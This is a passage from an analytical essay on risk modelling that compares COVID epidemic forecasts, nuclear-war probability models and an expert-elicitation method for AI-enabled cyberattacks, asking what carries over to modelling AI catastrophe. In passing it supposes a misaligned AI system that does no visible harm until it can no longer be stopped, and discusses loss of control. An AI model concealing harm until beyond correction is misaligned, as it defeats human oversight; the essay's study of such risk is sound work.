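That calculation assumes that people go on meeting each other as usual while thousands die. To drop the assumption, a modeller can let β depend on f, the number of deaths per million people per day:

β = β₀ / (1 + αf)

If α is 0.1, contacts halve when deaths reach 10 per million per day, and the reproduction number becomes 2.5 × s / (1 + 0.1f). While nearly everyone is susceptible, it equals 1 when f is 15. When deaths are below that level, infections and deaths grow until people become more careful, and when deaths are above it, infections shrink and people relax. Deaths therefore settle near 15 per million per day, then decline slowly as immunity builds up, to 10 when 20% of people have caught the virus and to 5 when 40% have. The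 result is a long plateau instead of one huge wave, and the total share of people infected slowly approaches 60%, not 89%.

The table shows roughly how many people have caught the virus a year after the plateau begins. The values of α are invented.

| How people respond | Deaths per million per day at first | Infected after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts halve at 5 deaths | 7.5 | 22% |
| Contacts halve at 10 deaths | 15 | 36% |
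| Contacts halve at 20 deaths | 30 | 50% |
| No response | No plateau, one large wave | 89% |

Changing R₀ in the second row to 2 gives 26%, and changing it to 3 gives 44%. So in this example, a twofold error about human caution changes the result more than a fairly large error about the virus.

The plateau also depends on people reacting at once. But deaths lag infections by several weeks, so infections overshoot before people become frightened, and people stay careful for a while after infections have dropped. With these delays, the same equation produces waves.

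### Report 9

In the best-known COVID model, people did not become more cautious on their own as deaths rose. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues), published by Imperial College London on 16 March 2020, simulated individual people in Great Britain and the United States. They lived in households, went to schools and workplaces, and infected each other there or in the wider community. The model used an R₀ of 2.4, with alternative values from 2.0 to 2.6, and assumed that 0.9% of infections were fatal.

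The report predicted 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, with 81% of people infected. (The four equations above would give 88% for the same R₀, but the simulation has a more realistic pattern of contacts.) These figures left out the extra deaths that would occur if hospitals were overwhelmed. They also assumed no control measures or spontaneous changes in behaviour, which the report called "unlikely". That condition was never met, probably in part because the report informed the British government's change of policy. Comparing the 510,000 with the actual death toll therefore doesn't test the model.

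For the scenarios with control measures, the modellers had to decide how far people would comply:

| Measure | Assumed compliance | Assumed effect on those who comply |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms stay at home for 7 days | 70% | Contacts outside the household fall by 75% |
| Their whole household stays at home for 14 days | 50% of households | Contacts in the community fall by 75%; contacts at home double |
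| People over 70 keep their distance | 75% | Contacts fall by 50% at work and 75% elsewhere outside the home; contacts at home rise by 25% |

These are judgements about society, entered in the simulation as numbers. Ferguson and colleagues described their assumptions as plausible and largely pessimistic. They concluded that these three measures together would halve the deaths but still leave about 250,000 in Great Britain, with hospitals overwhelmed. Although the report warns that much depends on how people respond, its results tables vary R₀ and the timing of the measures but not the compliance rates, which is a real gap in its sensitivity analysis.

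The simulation also includes government decisions, which follow a rule. In one scenario, officials impose social distancing and close schools when intensive-care units record 100 new COVID patients in a week, and lift these measures when the number falls to 50. The measures are then in force about two-thirds of the time. The epidemic therefore affects policy in the simulation, but the modellers chose the rule to see what it would achieve, not to predict that any government would follow it.

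The model did well on openness to inspection, though not at first. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon released the files that reproduce the main British results tables in *CovidSim Report 9*. CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent person reruns the code, issued a certificate for them.

### A judgement nobody wrote down

While the Imperial team was assigning percentages to compliance, British officials were using a different theory of public behaviour that did not appear in any equation. *Behavioral Fatigue* (Harvey, 2020) traces this theory. On 9 March, Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer, told a press conference that if the government acted too early, people would get fatigued and find it hard to keep going. Patrick Vallance, the Chief Scientific Adviser, made much the same argument three days later. On 13 March, SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies,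 noted in its minutes some evidence that quarantine gets harder to comply with over time. It called this evidence "not strong" but the effect "intuitive", and said there was no comparable evidence for social distancing.

By 16 March, 681 behavioural scientists had signed an open letter asking the government to publish its evidence or reconsider. According to Harvey, who signed it, the government published none. Nobody admitted introducing the idea. Press reports attributed it to the Behavioural Insights Team, a unit known for advising ministers on "nudges", but the team denied introducing it, as did members of SAGE and its behavioural subgroup. A Whitehall source said the idea came from Whitty, who was reportedly thinking of patients who don't finish their prescriptions.

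Harvey then looked for the evidence himself. Thirteen surveys in Hong Kong during the 2009 swine flu pandemic found that social distancing declined as the outbreak went on, but so did people's worry about infection. In the equation above, a drop in perceived risk is enough to bring contacts back up without any fatigue. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, some quarantined Canadians stayed in past their release date. Harvey concluded that fatigue was either a naïve idea or a convenient excuse, but his evidence supports only the weaker claim that nobody knew whether it was real. *The UK COVID-19 Response* makes the case better. It says that fatigue may be intuitively plausible, but that behavioural scientists said it was not a documented phenomenon, and that a hunch is not enough to justify withholding a lockdown that could save lives.

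A rough calculation would have exposed a problem with the argument. Report 9 assumed that infections were doubling about every five days and that an average of 6.5 days passed between one infection and the next. A one-week delay then means 2^(7/5), or 2.6 times, as many infections on the first day of lockdown. Suppose lockdown brings R down to 0.75. Getting infections back down by a factor of 2.6 takes 3.4 rounds of transmission, so waiting a week to keep people from tiring of the lockdown would make it about 22 days longer.

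This applies if the aim is to drive infections down to a low level. Until 16 March the government had been aiming only to slow the epidemic, and for that purpose there was a case for waiting that did not depend on fatigue. Ferguson and colleagues also thought that if a temporary package was introduced too early, the virus could return when it ended. Press conferences did not distinguish the two reasons for delay. Writing them as equations separates them, so one can ask how quickly compliance would have to fade before waiting became the better choice.

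Britain locked down on 23 March. The official inquiry found that the failure to act sooner could have caused more than 20,000 deaths (Dunton, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*). It is unclear how many of those deaths were due to the fatigue theory, since the delay had other causes. But the inquiry's chair, Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, cites the advice on fatigue as an example of a lack of accountability, which she attributes to a fragmented system in which several teams handled behavioural questions. The Behavioural Insights Team has since said that the decisions made in this episode were at odds with behavioural science.

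This is awkward for the mixed model, because experts' judgement about society was used alongside an explicit technical core, as Martin recommends, and it went badly. But that judgement had no defined quantity, named source, written reasons or range, which are what make elicitation respectable. Imperial's 50% for household quarantine was also a judgement, but a critic could find it, object to it and replace it with another number.

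### What improved the forecasts

From April 2020, the US Forecast Hub collected and archived predictions of COVID deaths from dozens of teams every week, so researchers can compare how well different kinds of model worked. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) compared 490,210 forecasts from 61 models, looking up to 20 weeks ahead. For forecasts up to about a month ahead, models that fitted curves to past data did better than most models built on SEIR equations. Beyond four or five weeks, the order reversed. The best group of models overall combined SEIR equations with "state resetting", which means adjusting the numbers of exposed and infectious people to match the latest data before each forecast.

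Hardly any of these models included people's reactions to the epidemic. Rahmandad and colleagues could confirm only one that did, and its main scenario imposed restrictions once projected deaths passed 8 per million per day. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* also found just one. Other models held behaviour constant or extrapolated it. According to *Accurate long-range forecasting of COVID-19 mortality in the USA*, holding the parameters constant is roughly valid for forecasts a week ahead but not for four weeks or more.

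Rahmandad and colleagues therefore built a deliberately simple model, SEIRb, with the four SEIR groups, state resetting and a behavioural term:

β = β₀ × w / (1 + αf′)^k

Here w is the effect of weather, f′ is the death rate as people perceive it after a delay, and k sets how steep the response is. The delay can differ for rising and falling deaths, since people may take precautions faster than they abandon them. The term covers both government restrictions and private caution. The team estimated α, k and the delays separately for each state from its record of cases and deaths, without input from sociologists.

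They tested SEIRb on 46 forecast dates in 53 states and territories. It beat the median of all the models, which is a hard standard, and ranked second among the individual models for horizons beyond five weeks. Without the behavioural term, it did much worse than the median and worse than most individual models. State resetting, by comparison, stopped helping after about eight weeks. SEIRb did not include vaccines, age groups, hospitals or travel.

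The same feedback explains why a crude forecast that repeated the latest number of deaths beat many of the models. This result makes sense if caution keeps pushing R back towards 1.

A large reservation is that Rahmandad and colleagues built SEIRb already knowing that the epidemic had come in waves, and they admit that hindsight probably helped. Each forecast used only data available at the time, but they could use later knowledge when choosing the model's structure. They also stopped before the Delta variant and mass vaccination changed the course of the epidemic. The comparison of SEIRb with and without its behavioural term is more convincing than SEIRb's rank, because both versions benefit from hindsight about everything else.

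*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) evaluated 79 weeks of the Hub's forecasts, as they were made. Of the 28 models, 7 assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period, which is a looser requirement than having it respond to deaths. The Hub's ensemble, which combined all eligible models each week, had 39% less error than the crude repeat-last-week forecast and was the only entry to beat it in every location. Ten of the 28 models, counting the crude forecast itself, did no better than the crude forecast. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, however, combined forecasts did well but didn't clearly beat the individual models.

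Even the American ensemble predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, its 95% intervals contained the true number less than 80% of the time. Errors four weeks ahead were about 76% larger than errors one week ahead, and the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state had errors 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* found that the typical error after twelve weeks was about 25% among international models released in July 2020, but Imperial's was 98.8%. So Cowen was right that COVID models can be tested against data, but many of them failed those tests.

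### People against the models

If judgement handles social questions better than equations do, human forecasters should outperform models where the outcome depends on what people do next. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) found some evidence of this in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. For 21 weeks they collected forecasts from researchers and volunteers, and compared the average with an ensemble of models. Two weeks ahead, the average human forecast had 11% less error than the ensemble on cases but 26% more on deaths.

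One plausible explanation is that most deaths in the next two weeks come from infections that have already happened, so forecasting them is largely a matter of calculating delays, while new cases depend more on how people will behave. That would fit Martin's division of labour. But the study is small. Most of its 32 participants dropped out after one forecast, the typical target had six forecasters, and the only two people who took part every week were among its authors.

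A follow-up, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, tested something close to the mixed model by comparing two kinds of forecast from mid-2021. In one, people predicted cases and deaths directly. In the other, people predicted only the reproduction number, which depends partly on public behaviour, and software calculated cases and deaths from it. The mixed version did about as well as the direct forecasts on cases and worse on deaths.

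### What carries over to AI

COVID modellers put the public's response into an equation, and it was the most valuable part of SEIRb. That counts against any general rule that social steps have to stay outside the mathematics. The equation is a measured response curve rather than an economist's model of incentives, since α isn't derived from what people want. This third option was missing from the exchange of August 2023.

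Unlike models of existential catastrophe, COVID models could be checked repeatedly against outcomes. The Hub gathered more than 92 million individual predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, and they could be compared with new death counts every week. A team whose forecast was wrong in May could fix it in June. In *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) scored 22 models with Cooke's method, treating each as an expert answering test questions. Rahmandad and colleagues warn that dozens of data points can mislead and that reliable comparisons need thousands. There are no data points for existential catastrophes, and there would be no chance to correct a model after one.

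Modellers of AI risk are in a position closer to that of Ferguson and colleagues in March 2020, who had to assume compliance rates of 50% or 70% because nobody had observed the public in that situation before. AI modellers have even less evidence, since the Imperial team could draw on the early outbreak in Wuhan and the 1918 influenza pandemic.

SEIRb also averages over millions of people, and whole states repeatedly responded in similar ways, but a decision by one cabinet doesn't average out. Italy locked down on 9 March and Britain two weeks later, and a smooth curve relating deaths to caution can't be used to predict which prime minister will hesitate. The halt to deployment in the elicitation example is a single decision like these. The reactions of consumers and ordinary business customers to a run of AI accidents might average out better, and somebody could start collecting data on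 them now.

Even without data, an AI modeller can borrow the form of the equation. Instead of fixing the probability that a government restricts AI, the model can let it rise, after a delay, with the damage people have seen. Experts can supply ranges for the sensitivity and the delay. The delay alone could dominate the result. Infections that double every five days grow 18-fold in three weeks, and Report 9 put the lag before a measure shows up in hospital numbers at two to three weeks. If a misaligned system does no visible harm until it can no longer be stopped, f stays at zero until then, and people behave exactly as they would in the model with no behavioural response.

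## The nuclear comparison

Martin also made a comparison with nuclear weapons. He said that equations describe the physics of a bomb, but no equation describes whether Iran's leaders will decide to build one. That contrast omits the cases in between. Engineers calculate how likely a reactor is to melt down, which depends partly on the people running it, and a few analysts have calculated how likely the United States and Russia are to start a nuclear war by mistake.

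Even the physical effects of nuclear war are not fully understood. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study that the US Congress ordered, says that analysts know a lot about immediate deaths and injuries, from physics and test data, but much less about fires, damage to modern cities and nuclear winter. For social and longer-term effects, they rely heavily on how people behaved in other disasters.

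### Reactors and their operators

According to Jackson and colleagues, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. An event tree starts with an accident, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system. A fault tree for each system gives the probability at its branch.

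Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of a reactor's operation. Emergency cooling then fails if the power is out (0.3%), if both pumps break (0.2%), or if the operators don't switch to a second water supply in time (0.5%). The total chance of failure is about 1%, so the core melts about once in 100,000 reactor-years. If stress makes the operators' mistake three times as likely, cooling fails about 2% of the time and the core melts twice as often.

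WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its analysts treated operators roughly as they treated pumps, with an estimated error rate for each task. This is fairly reasonable because no operator wants the core to melt, and many operators carry out similar routine tasks, so analysts can count their mistakes.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty. The group could not say whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. It criticised the study's limited data, some of its statistics and its treatment of failures with a common cause. In the example, two pumps that each fail 4.5% of the time would both fail only 0.2% of the time if their failures were independent, but one maintenance worker can disable both by setting them wrongly.

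Error rates also work poorly for operators who misunderstand what is happening. In March 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, misleading instruments led the operators to believe that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. That would have been sensible if they had been right, which makes their mistake different from forgetting a step. A national leader who acts on a false alarm would be making the same kind of mistake.

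### False alarms and the decision to launch

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, combined a fault tree with a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how likely the United States or Russia is to mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what it believes is a counterattack. They left out deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches. (Barrett and Baum drew the ASI-PATH tree a few years later.)

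In the American procedure, a signal from one kind of sensor triggers a first conference, where staff check it. If a second kind of sensor confirms the signal, a second conference assesses the threat. If confidence is high, a third conference brings in the president, who must decide before incoming missiles could prevent a coordinated response. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the Russian procedure is similar.

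Political tension also affects what counts as confirmation of an attack. NORAD, the command that runs the American warning system, in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence. Any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence already suggests that an attack is likely, so one faulty sensor might be enough to produce high confidence. The technical and political steps therefore can't be fully separated, even inside the warning system.

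The table shows the main inputs in the preprint of June 2013.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms from one sensor, per country | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–1983 |
| Alarms that a second sensor confirms, per country | 0 or 2 a year | The same records |
| Chance that a US–Russian crisis begins | 0% to 6% a year, most likely 2% | A count of past crises |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
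| Chance that leaders launch on a serious alarm in calm times | One-third on average | One past case without a launch |
| Chance that they launch on a serious alarm in a crisis | Anything from 0% to 100%, all equally likely | No past cases |

Barrett and colleagues didn't ask experts for the last two values. They started from the assumption that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then updated it on the record. After n cases without a launch, the distribution of the launch probability p is:

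f(p) = (n + 1) × (1 − p)ⁿ, with an average of 1 / (n + 2)

The only case from calm times occurred in 1995, when Russian leaders considered a response to what turned out to be a Norwegian scientific rocket. With n = 1, the average probability of a launch is one-third. A second such incident without a launch would lower it to one-quarter. These values reflect ignorance about leaders and do not draw on the large literature on how governments make nuclear decisions, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge.

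One can roughly reproduce the calm-time half of the calculation by hand. Confirmed alarms averaged six every seven years in the United States. Assuming the same for Russia, the two countries have about 1.7 a year between them, or 63 over the 37 years for which the model assumes that the warning systems have been in place. Applying the same formula to the step from a confirmed alarm to the leaders, with n = 63, gives an average of 1/65. So:

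Launches in calm times = 1.7 × 1/65 × 1/3 ≈ 0.009 a year

Halving the alarm rate barely changes this answer, because the shorter record of harmless alarms makes each alarm look about twice as likely to reach the leaders. This offset is weaker in the full simulation, but the risk still falls by less than the alarm rate does. Replacing the one-third with 1% cuts the calm-time risk from 0.9% a year to about 0.03%. The alarm rate has the best data of any input, but it affects the risk much less than the one-third, which rests on a single data point.

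The simulation gave a mean probability of 2% a year and a median of 0.9%. The 90% range ran from 0.02% to 7%, a factor of 350. In a second version, where leaders never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the mean was 1%, the median 0.3%, and the range 0.001% to 5%.

Barrett and colleagues checked these results against history. Thirty-seven years without an inadvertent war are grounds for rejecting an annual probability above about 8%, and their estimates fall below that. The test is easy to pass, because the chance of 37 years without such a war is 47% at a risk of 2% a year and 99% at 0.02%, so the record is only about twice as likely under the lower figure.

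They also noted that the engineer Martin Hellman had estimated the chance of nuclear war at about 1% a year, close to their median. But his estimate covers every route to war, while theirs covers only one. They took their range for the frequency of crises from him, so his estimate doesn't independently support theirs.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. If a false alarm takes y minutes on average to resolve and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that it is still unresolved when time runs out is:

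P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

The central value for y is 3.5 minutes. Russian leaders who launch on warning have about 16 minutes if the signal indicates missiles from the American mainland, which leaves a 1% chance that the alarm is unresolved. If it indicates missiles from a submarine near the Russian coast, they have almost no time, and the chance is close to 100%. Keeping missile submarines far from the other country's shores would lower the median risk from 0.9% to 0.5% a year if one country did it and to 0.3% if both did. If both countries took their forces off alert half the time, the risk would fall to 0.5%. The relative reductions depend less on the unknown launch probability than the total risks do, because that probability applies both with and without the policy.

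### Fourteen routes to war

False alarms are only one way for a nuclear war to start. Hellman's own model covers a war that grows out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, and *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) explains it as a chain of four steps. Hellman counted three events in fifty years that could have started such a crisis, or 0.06 a year, and one of the three did. He had no record for estimating the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, or the chance that this grows into full-scale war, so he used a range of 10% to 50% for each.

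Low: 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.02% a year

High: 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.5% a year

The 25-fold range comes entirely from the two decisions. Baum and colleagues add that the first two numbers should also have been ranges, because a slightly different history could have produced one starting event or five.

Their own model has fourteen scenarios in two branches. In the first branch, a state knows that it isn't under nuclear attack but strikes first because of some other threat. This can grow out of a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting, and the escalation can be intentional or inadvertent, which makes six scenarios. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun, perhaps because of a computer fault, a military exercise or a terrorist bomb. The annual rate of nuclear war is:

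λ = λ(threats) × P(first strike given a threat) + λ(false beliefs) × P(launch given a false belief)

A crisis can raise all four terms at once, so estimating each from an average year and multiplying would understate the risk.

Baum and colleagues collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but declined to calculate a probability because they thought it would require considerable guesswork and probably be quite mistaken. The obstacle is that people disagree about how close the incidents came to nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain ordered the torpedo readied, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to permit the launch. By other accounts, Arkhipov helped calm the captain, but the submarine was never close to firing.

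Sixty incidents in 72 years imply a rate of nuclear war of about 0.8% a year if each had a 1% chance of ending in one, but about 0.008% if each had a 0.01% chance. We can't tell which chance is right by listing more incidents. The record has another bias, because people could not be studying it if one of the incidents had destroyed civilisation.

### What specialists accept, and what they estimate

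Nobody in the literature on nuclear war risk seems to require that a model represent a president's state of mind mathematically. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* lists formal models, scenarios, wargames and surveys as the existing ways of studying the risk, each with limitations. Such modeling is accepted but uncommon. After an extensive search, Baum and colleagues found only a handful of studies in seven decades that had tried to model or quantify the probability of nuclear war. Hellman had called for prestigious scientific bodies to do this work, and a committee member writing for Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory, credits him with prompting the National Academies study.

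The National Academies committee compared nine kinds of method, including probabilistic risk assessment, game theory and models that simulate individual actors, but didn't calculate a risk itself. It concluded that each method suits different questions. Direct evidence about nuclear war is scarce, and for some parts of the problem analysts often have only information from experts. The committee therefore accepted expert judgement as an input, on condition that analysts show where it came from and how it affects the result. It considered it unclear how relevant an overall risk figure is to policy, and concluded that relative risks may be more useful to a decision maker than absolute ones, which fits the submarine example.

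The Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people before 2045 (Williams, Karger and colleagues, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 2024). The median specialist said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while a sample of the American public said 10%.

Spread evenly over 21 years, the specialists' 5% is about 0.24% a year. The 2013 model's median of 0.9% a year would add up to 17% over the same period, and its mean of 2% a year would add up to 35%, for inadvertent war between just two countries. The events aren't identical, since a launch might kill fewer than 10 million people, but that hardly explains such a large gap. Barrett and colleagues had warned that the model's flat distributions probably make some inputs too high. The specialists' estimates aren't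 backed by a track record either. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, but that was the most likely outcome even if 20% was correct. Most evidence that people can forecast well comes from questions about events one to six months ahead.

A treaty might reduce the danger directly, or it might only be a sign that relations had already improved. The example of a halt to AI deployment raised the same problem, and Williams and colleagues handled it well in their survey by telling participants to count only the direct effect. On that basis, the median specialist thought a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25%, and superforecasters said 15%. The specialists gave such a network a 15% chance of adoption. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation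 Risks* (2025) also argues that forecasting can help governments manage escalation.

### Whether Iran builds a bomb

Martin's claim about Iran is wrong if taken literally. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, had built a mathematical model of this question by February 2009.

His method starts with a list of players, nearly 90 of them for Iran, including the president, the Supreme Leader and the UN Security Council. Each player gets numbers for its preferred outcome, its desire for that outcome, its power and its resolve. *Computer game theory models*, a blog post quoting a newspaper profile of him, gives the values for President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. His preferred outcome was 180 on a scale where higher numbers meant closer to a bomb. He scored 90 out of 100 for desire, 5 for power and 90 for resolve.

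The simplest way to combine such numbers is an average weighted by desire times power. Add one invented player who prefers 100, with a desire of 80 and a power of 50:

(180 × 90 × 5 + 100 × 80 × 50) / (90 × 5 + 80 × 50) ≈ 108

Ahmadinejad wants the bomb more but moves the result by only eight points. According to the quoted profile, even a simple ranking by desire and support predicts reasonably well. The full program also simulates how players might press one another to change position. This comes close to what the critic of MTAIR wanted, because the outcome changes when a player's aims or power change.

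Bueno de Mesquita predicted that Iran would come close to building a bomb but wouldn't complete one. The Kellogg School (2010) called this on target a year later, which was rather early to judge. In 2024, Williams and colleagues were still asking specialists whether Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by 2030, so the prediction that Iran wouldn't complete a bomb had held for fifteen years. But anyone who expected no bomb would have done equally well. The model also included Ahmadinejad, who left office in 2013, so what happened under his successors is little evidence that the model worked.

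The case for Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's forecasting method rests more on its overall record. Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling* reports that two evaluations, one by academics and one by the CIA, found about 90% of his predictions accurate. The political scientist Stephen Walt objected that he had made most of them privately for clients, so outsiders couldn't check the figure. The 90% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a simple guess would have been right on the same questions.

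The inputs are the larger problem for anyone who wants to avoid expert judgement. Bueno de Mesquita relies on political or business experts to identify and describe the players, and sometimes compiles the numbers himself from newspapers and journals. The equations calculate what follows if Ahmadinejad's power is 5, but a person chose 5 rather than 30. Bueno de Mesquita's model is therefore another mix of calculation and judgement, in which people judge each player's aims and strength rather than the final decision. That can be an improvement, since specialists may know who has influence in Tehran better than they can forecast what the Iranian government will do. Martin's claim still holds in a narrower form, which is that nobody has published a model of such decisions whose accuracy outsiders have been able to confirm.

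A pathway also needs a probability, and the Iran prediction gave only a single outcome. Williams and colleagues did get a probability from specialists, whose median estimate was a 25% chance that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by 2030. If it did, the median specialist would raise their estimate of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by half. Very few participants came from the Middle East.

### Near misses as data

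Barrett and colleagues could estimate alarm rates in 2013 because they had counts of past alarms, including hundreds of false ones. AI developers have only begun to collect comparable records, mostly since the incidents of 2026. A similar model for AI could use records of how often monitoring flags a system's behaviour as dangerous, how often staff pass the warning upwards, how long they take to resolve it, and what executives then decide. Organisations can also stop publishing such data. NORAD has chosen not to release its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so the 2013 estimate relied on figures about thirty years old.

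A near miss can also raise or lower an estimate. In the Norwegian rocket incident, a false alarm reached a head of state, who chose not to launch. The formula above counts only the decision not to launch. If AI companies contained 50 serious incidents in a row, the same formula would give an average chance of 1 in 52 that they fail to contain the next one. This would be a fair estimate only if the next system were much like the previous ones. Barrett and colleagues could at least argue that the basic design of the warning systems had stayed the same since about 1975, whereas AI companies replace their leading systems several times a year.

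## Joining the parts and checking the result

A complete pathway needs inputs from several sources. A modeller might take the capability step from a trend in benchmark scores, the chance of misalignment from a panel of AI researchers, and a government's response from a wargame and a second panel. How the modeller joins these inputs can change the answer as much as any single input does.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a six-step procedure for this in December 2025. Murray and colleagues developed it while modelling how criminals and states might use AI in cyberattacks.

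1. The analyst chooses scenarios, each a combination of an actor, a target and a method of attack. The categories for cyberattacks give 560 combinations. The analyst drops most of them, either because they are unrealistic (amateur hackers rarely attack well-guarded military targets) or because AI would hardly help.
2. The analyst splits each scenario into four parameters: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The chance of success splits further into the stages of the attack.
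3. The analyst estimates a baseline, meaning the value of every parameter in a world where attackers get no real help from AI. Crime statistics, incident reports and case studies supply most of these values.
4. For each parameter, the analyst picks an indicator of what AI systems can do. This is usually a benchmark whose tasks resemble that part of the attack, ranked by difficulty.
5. Experts estimate how AI changes the parameter, using the IDEA protocol. For each of about five benchmark tasks, they suppose that it is the hardest one an AI system can solve, and give the value that the parameter would then have.
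6. A Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and draws all the inputs from that expert's estimates.

As an invented example, suppose 100 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of the four parameters by 30%, the damage rises to about $57 million a year, although none of the four increases would look alarming alone.

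The fifth step makes the estimates reusable. When a company releases a new AI system, anyone can look up the estimated risk from its benchmark scores without reconvening the panel. This partly addresses the complaint that experts' estimates stay fixed when the world changes, because these estimates change with what AI can do, though not with new laws or changes in what attackers want.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

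*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the six steps to nine scenarios, from an amateur who redirects invoice payments to a state that steals missile designs. It takes the stages of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving through it. An attack succeeds only if every required stage succeeds. The indicators are two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities).

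The team approached 43 security specialists, and nine took part. They estimated only one scenario, in which criminals steal and lock a small or medium-sized company's data and demand a ransom. It had ten parameters with five tasks for each, so each person had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. The team's simulated panel of five language-model specialists estimated all nine scenarios, including the ransomware one for comparison with the humans.

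For the best AI systems of October 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. It was below the baseline in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies.

Part of the reason for the fall is that the simulated specialists thought current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. The rest is statistical. The simulated specialists often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, and for quantities such as damage the study calculates the mean as:

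Mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage from one attack ranges from $1 million to $21 million and is most likely $2 million, with a mean of $5 million. If an estimator lowers the maximum to $3 million but keeps the minimum and most likely values the same, the mean drops to $2 million. So the espionage result is weak evidence that AI makes defence contractors safer.

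In the ransomware scenario, the simulated specialists' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the computer multiplies the parameters, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated specialists' estimate. Neither group was entirely reliable. One human expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every task. The simulated specialists sometimes estimated less risk from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, even though the instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones.

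Eight of the nine results therefore depend on an estimator that gave a much smaller increase than people did in the only scenario that allowed a comparison. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider them more useful for setting priorities. But the study offers no simple rule for setting priorities either, because none of the four parameters explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

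### From cybercrime to loss of control

This method is easier to apply to cyberattacks than to loss of control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) points out that cyber modellers have a standard breakdown of attacks and decades of data on threats, while people modelling loss of control have neither. Murray and colleagues believe that their method would also work for loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They note that the baseline step works differently for loss of control, because without AI there is no loss of control to AI. Experts have to estimate the risk itself, whereas the ransomware panel only had to estimate how much AI changes a known rate.

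They make no such claim for diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as labour market disruption. Many political steps are like this. If companies and ministries gradually hand their decisions to AI systems, there are no separate attempts to count each year, and each decision to delegate can make the next one easier. A government's choice to halt deployment after an incident fits the method better, because it is a single event with a known decision-maker. A modeller could therefore use the six steps for decisions made in a crisis, but would need another method for slow political change.

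The cyber study also leaves out how defenders would respond, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. Report 9 similarly left out spontaneous caution, and a behavioural response turned out to matter a great deal in the COVID forecasts. The omission may be tolerable in a model of one year of ransomware, but a ten-year pathway to catastrophe gives companies and governments many chances to react.

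One alternative is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies to AI. An analyst maps who is supposed to control what, such as a regulator controlling a company and the company controlling its AI system, and looks for ways each instruction could be unsafe. The method suits feedback between institutions, but it produces a list of weaknesses rather than a probability.

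### Thresholds and hazard searches

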